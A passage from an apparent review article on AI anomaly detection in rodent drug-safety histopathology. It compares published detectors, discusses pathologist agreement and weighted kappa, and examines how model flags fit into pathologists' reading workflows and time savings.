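This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ describes how embeddings usually spread around their class averages, and the formula gives more weight to departures in directions where tissue varies little. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. Tissue that is 2 units from the average on only the first number has a distance of 1, while tissue 2 units away on only the second has a distance of 4.

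Methods based on Mahalanobis distance usually measure the distance to the nearest class and apply one threshold to all classes. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead use a network to predict a class for each pixel, such as "healthy" or "necrosis", and then measure the pixel's distance to that class. Each class has its own threshold, set so that 99.6% of the training and validation pixels predicted to be in the class fall within it. The software labels pixels beyond the threshold "unknown".

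### A detector trained on healthy mouse liver

Zingman's team, at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, found that the detector's accuracy depended heavily on the encoder. With an encoder trained on everyday photographs, the detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76%. The team then trained the encoder to distinguish 16 kinds of healthy tissue, each a combination of species, organ and stain. Laboratories already know all three for every slide, so labeling takes almost no extra work. To distinguish mouse liver from rat liver, for example, the encoder has to detect fine differences in structure.

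The team also added a term to the training objective that pulled the embeddings of healthy mouse liver towards their average, a:

loss = classification error + average of ½‖xᵢ − a‖² over the healthy mouse liver tiles

A tighter cluster makes lesions outside it easier to detect. With both changes, balanced accuracy rose to 95.9%, averaged over two stains. For haematoxylin and eosin, the usual stain in safety studies, sensitivity was about 93% and specificity about 96%.

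These figures are for single tiles, and the test disease was a fatty liver disease that spreads through the organ. The team scored each slide by the share of its tiles that the detector flagged. At a specificity of 96%, a healthy slide with 2,000 tiles would have about 80 false flags. A disease that affects half the liver would add several hundred more and stand out, but a patch of inflammation in five tiles would add at most five. Zingman and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have difficulty detecting small local lesions.

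The detector also missed a mild change that a pathologist could see. The team examined livers from mice given carbon tetrachloride, a liver poison, some immediately after dosing and others after 4, 8 or 12 weeks of recovery. The detector gave a strong signal immediately after dosing. In the recovery groups, its signal was no different from that of healthy controls, although the pathologist still found low-level inflammation. Anyone relying on this signal to judge recovery in a safety study would have wrongly concluded that the damage had healed.

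In a separate toxicity study in mice, the share of flagged tiles rose with the dose, consistent with the original pathologist's diagnosis. False flags in healthy tissue were mostly on folds, tissue edges and vessels containing blood.

### Rat kidneys from 158 compounds

Slootweg, García-De-La-Puente and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger and harder test in *Self-supervised large-scale kidney abnormality detection in drug safety assessment studies*. They used all 29,168 kidney slides in TG-GATEs, which came from studies of 158 compounds. Staining and handling probably varied, because three contract laboratories carried out the studies and the collection took ten years to build.

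The team split the slides by compound, so that every test compound was new to the model. The training set had 12,341 slides, all recorded as normal, from 83 compounds. The team used 7,292 slides from another 41 compounds to choose the settings, and 7,288 slides from the remaining 34 compounds to test the model. About 15% of the slides in each of the last two sets were abnormal.

The encoder was UNI, a general pathology foundation model. It converted each patch into 1,024 numbers, and the team took either the average or the maximum of each number across all the patches on a slide to produce a single list of 1,024. UNI's developers had trained it only on private slides, so its training data, unlike TRACE's, could not have included the test slides.

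The simplest detector measured the distance from each test slide to the nearest normal training slide. Its AUC was 0.48 with averages and 0.50 with maximums, which is no better than guessing. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, slides from the same compound tended to cluster, while normal and abnormal slides were mixed. One likely reason is that a summary of the whole slide dilutes a small lesion, whereas a slightly darker stain changes every patch.

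The team then trained an autoencoder on the same slide summaries. It compressed the 1,024 numbers to 512 and then to 256, with a penalty that kept most of the 256 code values z close to zero:

loss = average squared error + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z₂₅₆|), with λ = 1

The AUC on the test compounds was 0.62. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 58%. The negative predictive value was 89%, against 85% for a program that marked every slide as normal. Slootweg and colleagues suggest that a better version could rule out normal slides, but using the current one this way would leave more than a third of the abnormal slides unread.

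The threshold also performed differently on new compounds. On the 41 compounds used to choose it, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 42%. An estimate of 80% sensitivity based on those compounds would have been wrong by 18 points on the next 34. The paper also reports positive and negative predictive values of 43% and 79% for the slides from the first 41 compounds, but with 15% of slides abnormal, the stated sensitivity and specificity would give about 20% and 92%.

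The team also grouped the lesions by size:

| Scale of lesion | Test slides | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Within cells | 514 | 54% |
| Whole cells | 309 | 64% |
| Groups of cells | 390 | 63% |
| Tissue-level | 63 | 67% |
| Unspecified, such as death of the animal | 64 | 79% |

The model flagged 54% of slides with the smallest lesions, only 12 points more than the 42% of normal slides it flagged. The evidence that detection rises steadily with lesion size is weak. The two middle size groups have about the same detection rate, and the 67% rate for tissue-level lesions comes from only 63 slides, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

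Errors in the labels probably made the model look somewhat worse than it was. TG-GATEs records diagnoses per animal, so the team labelled every kidney slide from an animal with a lesion as abnormal. Such an animal often has two or three kidney slides, and the lesion might be on only one. Kuklyte's team had also found errors in the TG-GATEs records. Neither problem is likely to explain most of the gap between 0.62 and a usable score, but nobody has measured their effect.

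### Scoring small areas before the whole slide

Distance from normal was useless for the whole-slide summaries that Slootweg's team used, but other studies suggest that summarising each slide first lost a lot of information and that the distance can be informative for individual cells. In *Unsupervised Cellular Anomaly Detection in Toxicological Histopathology*, Juturu, Raipuria and colleagues (2026) measured nearest-neighbour distances for individual cells in rat liver and kidney. With an encoder pretrained on pathology images, this simple method had a higher AUC than more elaborate anomaly detectors. The number of abnormal cells it detected also showed a statistically significant difference between control and treated animals.

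Merck's GraphTox scores small areas of rat liver at several magnifications. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Preclinical Liver H&E Whole Slide Images*, Li, Shelton and colleagues (2025) explain that a pathologist can see severe necrosis at low magnification but needs a closer view to judge small vacuoles. They pretrained an encoder, the "teacher", on 2.7 million liver patches from 819 rats. They trained a second network of the same design, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's embeddings, using patches from 40 normal slides. The anomaly score is the size of the mismatch between the two networks' embeddings, which should be larger on abnormal tissue.

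GraphTox calculates the mismatch for groups of 21 patches from the same place: one at 5× magnification, four at 10× and sixteen at 20×. If tᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and student's embeddings of patch i, the total is:

mismatch = S(s₁, t₁) + S(s₂, t₂) + … + S(s₂₁, t₂₁)

S is the Huber loss, which squares small differences but grows more slowly for large ones, so a few extreme values don't dominate. The slide score is an average over patches.

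On 158 slides, 74 of them abnormal, GraphTox had an AUC of 0.80. The same method with a newer version of UNI as the teacher reached 0.74, and the best version without the 21-patch groups reached 0.72. Li and colleagues report the gain over that last version as 11.1%, a relative figure; the absolute gain is 0.08. Their 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.84 looks too narrow for so few slides, since a standard formula gives about 0.73 to 0.87. They call the test set independent but don't report how many compounds it covers, so it may have been easier than Slootweg's. One of the three conference reviewers still recommended rejection after the team's reply, mainly because the paper left out comparisons with related methods.

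The best results for whole slides come from human medicine. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, studied stomach and colon biopsies from hospitals in Berlin and Munich. Ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 rarer conditions made up the rest. The team treated the common findings as "normal" and tried to detect the rare conditions without training on them.

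Their best method, outlier exposure, uses healthy and diseased tissue from other organs as stand-ins for anomalies. For the stomach model, the team trained a network to separate stomach patches from patches of prostate, kidney, liver and other tissue. A patch's anomaly score is the network's estimated probability that it belongs to the second group, and a slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches. On the Berlin slides, the AUC was 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. Nearest-neighbour distance on patches did almost as well, at 0.95 and 0.90. On the Munich slides, which came from a different scanner, the AUC for outlier exposure was 0.95 for the stomach and 0.86 for the colon.

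At a threshold low enough to flag every rare disease, the model cleared 36% of the common stomach cases but only 4% of the colon cases. The colon figure was low largely because of two subtle conditions, a harmless brown discolouration and an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria. Without them, it rose to 22%. The team set these thresholds on the same slides that it scored, so the results would probably be worse in a new hospital.

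A biopsy is also much smaller than a section of a rat's liver. If a liver slide has 20,000 tissue patches, the top 10% is 2,000 patches, so a lesion in 20 of them would make up only 1% of the slide score. Dippel and colleagues show that a model can detect diseases it was never trained on, but their accuracy figures don't apply to rat studies.

### Known lesions plus a category for the unknown

Graf's team, from the University of Tübingen and Boehringer Ingelheim, wanted a model that could name common lesions and flag unfamiliar ones. They collected 742 mouse liver slides from 44 studies, and a veterinary pathologist outlined areas of healthy tissue and of various lesions. The team trained the network on healthy tissue and eight types of lesion, and kept some studies entirely for testing. They also held back two categories from training, apoptosis (a form of cell death that affects single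 cells) and artefacts such as folds, blur and dirt.

The model classified 0.16% of abnormal pixels as healthy, averaged over the classes so that a rare lesion counts as much as a common one. It classified 0.35% of healthy pixels as abnormal. A lesion pixel counted as detected even if the model gave it the wrong lesion label, which makes sense for a safety check because the pathologist will look at the area anyway. The model put 94% of known-lesion pixels and 89% of held-out pixels in the right category.

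The model needed separate thresholds because the classes varied by different amounts. Healthy tissue made up about three quarters of the training pixels, so a single threshold mostly reflected how much healthy tissue varies. With a single threshold, the model labelled 28% of known-lesion pixels "unknown", compared with 4% with separate thresholds. Separate thresholds also raised the share of held-out pixels that the model mistook for a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%, though the model still flagged these pixels.

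Graf and colleagues also tested six other methods on the same network's output or embeddings. They classified between 21% and 42% of the held-out pixels as healthy, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the Mahalanobis method. Five of the six rely on the network's class predictions, and a network can classify tissue as healthy with high confidence even when its training data included nothing similar.

The size of the gap depends partly on the thresholds, which the team chose using slides without any held-out categories, as a developer would have to do in practice. With the thresholds that worked best on the test set, the best rival missed only 4%, although its false alarms tripled to 0.9%. The Mahalanobis method has the advantage of working well with thresholds chosen without examples of the unknown tissue.

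But the test included very little unknown tissue. Artefacts accounted for 0.90 million of the 1.06 million held-out pixels, and a fold or a severe blur looks nothing like healthy liver. Apoptosis was a fairer test, but only 29 areas of it were outlined, and it resembles single-cell necrosis and dividing cells, which the network had already learned. A stronger experiment would leave out each of the eight known lesions in turn and check whether the model still flags it. The model did mark some cells that nobody had labelled, and a pathologist confirmed that they were apoptotic.

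The team ran the model on six whole slides from control animals, and a pathologist inspected the false alarms. Most were at tissue edges or specks smaller than a cell nucleus. The team proposed removing them by ignoring edges and very small marks, but did not report how many alarms would remain. Ignoring edges would also hide any lesion there. The team did not compare how pathologists read slides with and without the model, so its effect on their speed and accuracy is unknown.

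The most accurate version averages the results of 36 overlapping passes and takes about 83 minutes per slide on one high-end graphics processor, or more than four and a half days for 80 livers. A single pass takes about three minutes but raises the average miss rate from 0.16% to 0.38%.

### Why the results differ so much

Slootweg's model missed 38% of abnormal slides and Graf's missed 0.16% of abnormal pixels, but slide rates and pixel rates are not directly comparable. If a normal mouse liver slide has 100 million tissue pixels, a false alarm rate of 0.35% means that 350,000 pixels are wrongly marked. A rule that flagged any slide with a marked pixel would then flag nearly every normal slide. It is just as hard to convert a pixel miss rate into a slide miss rate, because large lesions contribute more pixels here too.

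| Model | Tissue | Training information about lesions | Unit scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zingman and colleagues | Mouse liver | None | Tile | Balanced accuracy 95.9% |
| Slootweg and colleagues | Rat kidney | None | Slide | AUC 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues | Rat liver | None | Slide | AUC 0.80 |
| Graf and colleagues | Mouse liver | Outlines of eight lesion types | Pixel | 0.16% missed, 0.35% false alarms |
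| Dippel and colleagues | Human stomach and colon | Common diseases included as normal | Slide | AUC 0.95 and 0.91 |

The tests also differed in difficulty. Graf's team worked with one organ, one type of scanner and one company's archive, and most of its test lesions were of types the network had trained on. Slootweg's model was trained without any examples of lesions and was tested on 34 new compounds. The kidney also has more varied normal structures than the liver. An earlier generative model by Shelton and colleagues, cited by Slootweg and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.94 on patches from 14 slides. A model of the same general kind had an AUC of 0.61 when Merck's team tested it on 158 whole slides.

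The whole-slide results on rats are the most relevant to a laboratory that wants to know whether a model will catch an unfamiliar lesion somewhere on a slide, but they are also the weakest in the table.

### A healthy liver that looks abnormal

Liver cells store sugar as glycogen. On a standard slide, cells with plenty of glycogen look pale and open, while cells that have used it up look denser and pinker. Both can be healthy. Most of the healthy tissue in Graf's training set was rich in glycogen, and the model had trouble with livers that were not.

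The error can happen in two ways. If the network predicts "healthy" for a glycogen-poor cell, the software measures the distance between the cell's embedding and the average healthy embedding, and labels the cell "unknown" if that distance exceeds the threshold. This happened in a low-dose animal in the team's toxicity study. Alternatively, the network may predict "necrosis", because dying cells can also look dense and dark. If the embedding is close enough to the necrosis average, the map shows a lesion that doesn't exist. The team found false necrosis too. It attributed differences in the false alarm rate between its validation and test slides to glycogen.

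Graf and colleagues don't count the "unknown" label as an error in this case, since the tissue did differ from most of the training data. A pathologist would still have to check it, and in some studies the cause would be hard to work out. Unwell rats eat less and use up their glycogen, and the high-dose group is the most likely to be unwell. The flagged area could therefore grow with the dose, just as it would if the drug were damaging the liver. Comparing the dosed rats with well-fed controls would make the difference look more convincing. The pathologist can check food intake and body weight to see whether the animals had eaten less, which the model can't do because it receives only the image.

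Adding glycogen-poor healthy livers to the training set should reduce the false alarms, but it would also teach the model that dense, pink liver cells are normal. The model might then miss early drug damage that makes cells look similar.

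## Agreement between models and expert grading

Whether a model's flag is correct depends on whose diagnosis is used as the reference. For example, pathologists have no established threshold for how much glycogen in the liver is abnormal, so one expert may record a finding where another records nothing. A model that flags the liver would agree with only the first.

### Whose diagnosis counts

Researchers usually score a model against one pathologist's reading, a consensus of several pathologists, or the original study report.

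Graf and colleagues had one experienced veterinary pathologist outline lesions in mouse livers. Using a single reader is quickest, but as in Kuklyte's study, a model can score well partly by copying that reader's habits. Because the slides were so large, the pathologist outlined lesions only in selected regions of each one. Lesions outside those regions did not affect the model's score.

A consensus removes some individual errors, but the result depends on how the panel reaches it. Suppose each of three pathologists has a 60% chance of overlooking a faint lesion, independently of the others. If they vote, the majority misses it 65% of the time, slightly worse than one pathologist alone. If they discuss each slide and anyone who sees the lesion can point it out, the panel misses it only 22% of the time. Discussion also lets a confident or senior member sway the others, and neither method catches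 a lesion that all three regard as normal.

Study reports are plentiful, and the pathologists who wrote them had the control group for comparison. But a report omits lesions that the pathologist overlooked or considered too minor to record, so a model that marks one is scored as raising a false alarm, and a model that misses it is scored as correct. When TRACE's developers took normal patches from slides with no recorded lesion, they checked each patch for dividing cells and single dead cells that the records had left out. Old reports also use inconsistent terms. The TG-GATEs records use 66 names for liver lesions, and "Degeneration, fatty" and "Vacuolization, cytoplasmic" can both mean fatty change.

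At the STP (2026) symposium, Forest, Jenkins and colleagues from Merck and the software company AIRA Matrix presented an anomaly detector for rat hearts. In one treated group, it flagged a drug-related change that the pathologist had not considered noteworthy. If the detector had been scored only against the pathologist's diagnoses, this would have counted as an error.

### Detecting, naming and grading a lesion

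A pathologist has to notice a lesion, name it and grade it, and a model can be good at one of these tasks but poor at another. Fatty change and glycogen both leave pale spaces in liver cells, so a model may mark the right cells but misname the change. Clusters of inflammatory cells can look like extramedullary haematopoiesis, the formation of blood cells outside the bone marrow, which occurs naturally in rodents. Wrong grades can hide a drug's effect when the drug makes a common background finding more severe but not more frequent.

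Scoring each lesion separately counts a naming error twice. If a panel records moderate fatty change and a reader records moderate glycogen accumulation, the reader is scored as missing one moderate lesion and reporting another that isn't there, even though the reader found the right cells and judged their extent correctly.

### How weighted kappa treats a missed minimal lesion

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For severity grades, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Efficient Self-Supervised Grading of Prostate Cancer Pathology* (2025), which describes a model for human tissue, gives the formula:

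κ = 1 − (sum of all wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of all wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of grades, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of slides that the first rater put in grade i and the second in grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the first rater's total for grade i times the second rater's total for grade j, divided by the number of slides.

With five grades, from normal (0) to severe (4), the weight is 1/16 for a disagreement of one grade, 4/16 for two, 9/16 for three and 1 for four. Calling a minimal lesion normal therefore has one sixteenth the weight of calling a severe lesion normal.

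In a hypothetical example, a model gives the same grade as the consensus on 85 of 100 slides. The other 15 have minimal lesions, and the model grades all of them as normal.

| Grade | Slides, by consensus | Slides, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 65 |
| Minimal | 15 | 0 |
| Mild | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10 | 10 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 |

The observed disagreement is 15 × 1/16, or 0.94. The disagreement expected by chance, summed over all pairs of grades, is 25.3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.94/25.3, or 0.96, which is close to a perfect score even though the model missed every minimal lesion, or 30% of the abnormal slides. If the lowest harmful dose in a study caused only minimal lesions, a reader who relied on this model would set the NOAEL too high.

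Kappa depends heavily on the choice of weights. For the same 100 slides, it is 0.90 with linear weights, which rise in proportion to the number of grades between the two raters. Without weights, every disagreement counts equally and kappa is 0.76.

Kappa also depends on the mix of slides. If 85 slides were normal and 15 had minimal lesions, a model that graded every slide as normal would have a kappa of 0, even though it made the same 15 mistakes as the model in the table. The model in the table has a higher kappa because its slides included severe lesions.

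Experts also agree less on small lesions. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten readers examined 60 slides of human lymph nodes for cancer that had spread there. The average unweighted kappa between two readers was 0.770 across normal slides and slides with large deposits, but 0.382 across normal slides and slides with small deposits. Reading rat liver slides is a different task, but faint lesions are likely to cause the same difficulty.

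### TRACE and ten pathologists

In *Deep Learning-based Modeling for Preclinical Drug Safety Assessment*, the developers of TRACE compared the rat liver model with ten veterinary pathologists. They chose 100 slides from the test studies to cover a wide range of lesions and severities. Twenty came from undosed animals. The paper reports 22 studies, although its list of slides names 28 compounds.

The ten pathologists, all co-authors of the paper, worked in Switzerland, the United States and Britain and had an average of 10.2 years' experience after board certification. They studied 20 example images, then independently graded nine lesions on each slide as normal, minimal, mild, moderate or severe, with at most three minutes per slide.

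Afterwards, three of the ten, who often worked with rodent tissue, wrote a detailed scoring system and used it to review all 100 slides again. Their agreed grades became the reference standard. TRACE measures the percentage of tissue affected by each lesion, so the developers had to convert its output into grades. For each slide, they learned the conversion from the panel's grades on the other 99.

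TRACE agreed with the panel more closely than the average pathologist did on six of the nine lesions. Its developers report an overall advantage of 10.2% in quadratic-weighted kappa. They give an exact kappa value only for necrosis (0.876) and show the others on a chart.

Agreement between TRACE and the panel was lower for three lesions:

- Hypertrophy, or enlarged liver cells, is hard to recognise without normal cells nearby for comparison, and staining affects its appearance.
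- Glycogen deposits have no agreed threshold and resemble fatty change.
- Inflammatory cell infiltration resembles extramedullary haematopoiesis.

The pathologists differed widely from the panel on several lesions, especially fatty change, perhaps because some of them mistook it for glycogen.

The overlap between panel and readers favoured the pathologists, because three of them were partly compared with their own opinions. TRACE probably had a larger advantage, because its developers fitted its grades to the panel's scale, while the pathologists had graded the slides before the scoring system existed. A pathologist who consistently wrote "mild" where the panel wrote "moderate" lost marks on every such slide, whereas the conversion would have corrected TRACE's area measurements if they had been consistently too low. A fairer test would have given the readers the scoring system in advance,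 or adjusted each reader's grades in the same way.

For single-cell necrosis and dividing cells, the panel counted cells in ten high-magnification fields, starting with the worst area. A reader with three minutes for nine lesions could hardly have done the same. The developers acknowledge that quick reading may have led pathologists to underestimate necrosis. In a real study, the pathologist would also have the control slides for comparison.

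The study is good evidence that TRACE can reproduce a panel's grades for necrosis, but much weaker evidence that it reads livers better than a pathologist does. The developers don't report how many minimal lesions TRACE called normal, and such errors would barely lower kappa, because it was calculated with quadratic weights on a set of slides chosen for its range of severity.

### Five pathologists grading rat hearts

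Research on progressive cardiomyopathy, a heart disease of ageing rats, better shows how much pathologists disagree. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect, Classify, and Objectively Score Severity* (2020) describes an algorithm trained to mark dead tissue, scarring, inflammatory cells and mineral deposits in rat hearts. The percentage of the heart that the algorithm marked correlated strongly with the median grade from a panel of pathologists.

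Five pathologists graded rodent heart slides for *Inter-Rater and Intra-Rater Agreement in Scoring Severity of Rodent Cardiomyopathy* (2024). The slides included 200 new ones and 100 that the pathologists had already graded more than six months earlier. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 between each pathologist's two readings of the repeated slides, and was 0.56 between different pathologists. Inotiv, a research company that employs one of the co-authors, gives a range of 0.46 to 0.72 between pathologists, who scored severity from 0 to 5.

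Pathologists' inconsistency between repeat readings limits how well any model can score against one pathologist. Even a model that copied a pathologist's first set of grades exactly would have a kappa of only 0.64 to 0.80 against the second set. A model's kappa of 0.75 against one pathologist could therefore reflect the pathologist's inconsistency as much as the model's mistakes. Consensus grades from several pathologists are usually more consistent.

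The algorithm gave nearly identical results when it analysed the same slides again. The 2024 abstract concludes that algorithms like this can help pathologists increase sensitivity and specificity. Repeatability alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show which hearts were damaged.

### Kidney lesions that only the algorithm marked

A 2024 poster from NIEHS describes a case in which a model marked something that the reference pathologists did not. Thakur, Cunefare and colleagues tested two algorithms for early chronic progressive nephropathy, a common background disease of the rodent kidney. They trained one on 23 slides from one study, and the other on the same 23 plus five from a second study. Two pathologists who had not helped train the algorithms outlined lesions in selected regions of 18 other slides.

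The team compared the marked areas using precision, sensitivity and the Dice coefficient, which is another name for the F1 score:

| Test slides | Training slides | Precision | Sensitivity | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 23 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Study 1 | 28 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Study 2 | 23 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Study 2 | 28 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Training on five extra slides raised precision on the second study from 0.73 to 0.87. That study's staining or normal anatomy may have differed enough to cause errors in an algorithm that had not been trained on it. Sensitivity on the same study fell from 0.62 to 0.56, which the team treats as no real change. Only six test slides came from that study, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

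Both algorithms marked more lesions than the pathologists did. A third pathologist reviewed the extra marks and sorted them into true lesions, borderline changes and false alarms such as blood vessels. Some of these marks were on early lesions that the first two pathologists had left unmarked. The algorithms also missed some lesions that the pathologists had found.

A review like this is useful, but it can bias a comparison. The third pathologist reviewed the algorithms' extra marks but not the pathologists'. If a team then corrects the reference standard from these reviewed marks alone, some of the algorithms' false alarms can become correct detections, but the number of misses cannot change. A fairer review would mix both kinds of disagreement with areas that everyone considered normal, and hide the source of each mark.

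### Why an area measurement is not a grade

A model can measure the percentage of a heart that a lesion covers, which preserves differences that grades lose. If the boundary between minimal and mild is 5%, hearts with 4.9% and 5.1% damage get different grades, while hearts with 0.8% and 4.9% damage get the same grade. If a drug doubles the damage from 6% to 12% and both values count as mild, only the area measurement will show the increase.

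NIEHS (2024) found that an algorithm's area measurements explained only 47% of the variation in manual grades of mouse livers with inflammation and necrosis, although both methods showed the same trend between groups. Agreement on the measured areas was much higher, at 96% between the algorithm and a pathologist and 99.5% between two pathologists. The mismatch with the grades probably came more from differences in how much tissue each grade represented than from differences in where the lesions were marked.

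TRACE's developers use areas to compare dose groups directly. They average the affected percentage over the five animals in a group and calculate:

change = log₂(average % in dosed group ÷ average % in control group)

If a lesion covers 0.5% of the control livers and 4% of the dosed livers, the change is log₂(8), or 3. With hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, the method detected fatty change at daily doses of 30 mg/kg and above, and more of it at 100 mg/kg. To limit random noise, the developers ignore any lesion that covers less than 0.1% of the tissue. On a slide with 20,000 tissue patches, that cutoff is 20 patches, and the first sign of damage at a low dose could be smaller than that.

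Forest and colleagues' detector correctly marked small areas of degenerating heart muscle in rats, but the affected share of the tissue was too low to flag the slide. A pathologist can grade one such area as minimal and report it. For small lesions, the number of marked areas or the size of the largest one might work better than the total affected share. The STP abstract also describes a preparation artefact that raised the scores at one of the three laboratories so much that they were not comparable with the others.

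### Repeatability and drift

A model can give the same wrong answer each time it reads a slide, and such consistent errors do not average out over a group of 20 animals as a pathologist's random errors partly do. They do little harm if they affect the control and dosed groups equally. They do the most harm if they increase with the dose, as false findings of necrosis in glycogen-poor livers can.

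Analysing the same image file again is also an easy test. Rescanning the glass slide, or staining another slice of the same tissue, would show whether small differences in scanning or staining change the result.

The algorithm's consistency could still help detect diagnostic drift in a long study. Suppose a pathologist grades hearts with 4% to 6% damage as mild in the first week and moderate in the fifth. The pathologist may not notice the shift, but a plot of the grades against the algorithm's measurements, in the order the slides were read, would show it. The pathologist could then re-read slides from both weeks with the dates and dose groups hidden. Inotiv similarly suggests using its algorithm in peer review to flag large differences in scores.

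None of the studies above tested whether this reduces drift. The repeat readings of the hearts don't measure drift either, because a pathologist who drifted towards stricter grading could have the same kappa as one who graded inconsistently in both directions. The check would fail if the staining, scanning or model changed during the study, because the model's measurements could then shift too.

### Agreement with a model's help

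No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether pathologists agree better on animal safety slides when they use a model. The nearest evidence comes from a study of human diagnosis, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, in which pathologists graded slides for precancerous changes and invasive cancer with and without an AI tool. Agreement between two pathologists, measured by average linear-weighted kappa, rose from 0.616 without the tool to 0.736 with it.

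Agreement with the reference standard improved less, from 0.675 to 0.73. The pathologists became more accurate, but some of their extra agreement with one another may have come from accepting the same suggestions, including wrong ones. In a safety study, if a model labeled a minimal lesion "normal" and two pathologists accepted the label, they would agree perfectly but both miss the lesion.

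## Reading time and the model's place in the workflow

Laboratories can show pathologists a model's output before or after they form their own opinion. The same model can nearly double a pathologist's reading speed or slow it down, depending mostly on this choice.

### Four ways to use the same flags

In a hypothetical example, a liver slide from a high-dose rat has a small patch of dead cells near one edge, and the model has already analysed the scan and flagged the patch.

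If the laboratory shows flags during the first read, the pathologist opens the slide, sees a coloured mark over the patch, and can zoom in and record necrosis before looking over the rest of the tissue. If the model had missed the patch, the slide would have had no marks, but the pathologist would still have had to read the slide.

If the laboratory shows the model's flags only after an unaided read, the pathologist reads the whole slide and records a diagnosis before turning the flags on. A pathologist who overlooked dead cells then gets a second chance to find them.

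If the laboratory sorts slides by suspicion, the software moves this slide towards the front of the queue because of its high score. The pathologist reaches it sooner but still reads every other slide.

In a laboratory where pathologists read only the slides that the model flags, nobody would have looked at this rat's liver if the model had missed the patch.

### What safety laboratories use now

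Foresight, the tool from Deciphex and Charles River, shows flags during the first read. In an abstract in STP (2024), its developers describe models for 15 organs and 47 lesions that are common in short rat studies. The software lays a coloured mask over the tissue in the same program the pathologist uses to review the study. Charles River (2024) announced the launch in April and said the tool would speed up primary evaluation (the first pathologist's reading) and peer review.

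In *AI in Non-Clinical Pathology*, Aleksandra Zuraw, a veterinary pathologist at Charles River, describes the company's use of such a tool at both stages and places AI in both GLP and non-GLP studies. A webinar notice from Patholytix, Deciphex's brand for its safety-study software, mentions early adopters of Foresight 2.0 (*The AI-Enabled Toxicologic Pathologist*, 2025). None of these accounts gives the number of studies that pathologists have read with the tool. Zuraw reports more than 300 GLP studies read on whole-slide images, but pathologists can read such images without a model.

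In peer review, the reviewer may see the model's flags when first looking at the slides. If the first pathologist used the same model, it makes the two readings less independent.

Sorting is at an earlier stage. In an STP abstract, Forest and colleagues reported testing Merck's heart detector for prioritising slides in exploratory studies. Companies run such studies early, often outside GLP, to compare compounds or choose doses. In an abstract for the 2024 STP meeting, a team from Japan Tobacco and AIRA Matrix proposed its rat brain model for screening in early non-GLP studies. Early studies are a sensible place to start because a company normally examines the same organs again in a GLP study before it doses people.

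Showing flags after an unaided read is common in research on human diagnosis, but none of these companies says it does this routinely in safety studies. None says it leaves cleared slides unread in a GLP study, either.

### Faster viewing or a faster model

Digital slides can save pathologists some time even without a model. According to Patholytix, digital slides can be sorted with a click, while sorting and preparing glass slides takes two to three hours. Several pathologists can read a study at once, and a peer reviewer in another country doesn't have to travel or wait for a courier.

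Reading on a screen can also be slower than reading through a microscope. *Toxicologic Pathology Forum* (2025), an opinion article, discusses the time requirements and cost limitations of digital reading and concludes that whole-slide images are not ready to replace glass slides completely.

The only public figure for time saved in animal safety work comes from PATH-TOX, an EU-funded project that Janssen coordinated with Deciphex as a partner. *AI-driven abnormality detection via cloud-based software-as-a-service*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research results site, reports that the project's platform increased processing speed by "up to 42 %" on certain tasks. The project compared the platform with a conventional microscope in an analysis the article calls preliminary.

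A 42% increase in speed cuts the time a task takes by about 30%, so a task that took 100 minutes would take about 70 (100 ÷ 1.42). The 42% figure is a maximum. If the fastest-improving task made up a quarter of a pathologist's work and nothing else changed, the whole job would take about 7% less time. CORDIS doesn't name the tasks or give the number of pathologists or slides.

The comparison also cannot show how much the model contributed. The platform displays all the slides in a study as a montage, keeps each animal's dose and organ data beside its slides, and can show AI predictions. The article describes the predictions separately from the speed test and doesn't report whether pathologists had them switched on, so the 42% could come entirely from easier handling of slides.

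Deciphex and Charles River later ran a time-and-motion study of Foresight, which should be closer to the question. Such studies use observers or software to record how long each step of a job takes. The companies presented the results at a webinar in October 2024, and the panel included some of the pathologists who took part in the study. Patholytix's *Foresight* (2024), the webinar notice, promises "efficiency gains in reading studies" with no loss of accuracy or quality. It doesn't state the size of the gain, the number of readers, tissues or slides, or whether the pathologists without Foresight used a microscope or a screen.

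The 2024 STP abstract on Foresight describes how the developers built the models and predicts that they will improve efficiency, but it contains no reading times. The 2025 STP poster on Foresight V2 is about detection, and no poster title in the 2025 or 2026 STP index mentions a study of reading time. The companies may well have found a gain, but they sell the tool, and nobody outside can judge the claim without the figures.

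A study could separate the effect of the screen from that of the model by timing the same pathologists with a microscope, on a screen without the model's flags, and on a screen with them. Suppose the averages were 66, 60 and 47 seconds a slide. The screen would save 6 seconds and the model another 13, for a total of 19. If the microscope took only 50 seconds, the model would still save 13 seconds compared with the plain screen, but the laboratory would save just 3 seconds by switching from the microscope. A developer could then accurately report a saving of either 22% compared with the plain screen or 6% compared with the microscope.

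### Indirect evidence from hospitals

Researchers have timed human diagnosis much more often, but their results are only indirect evidence for safety studies.

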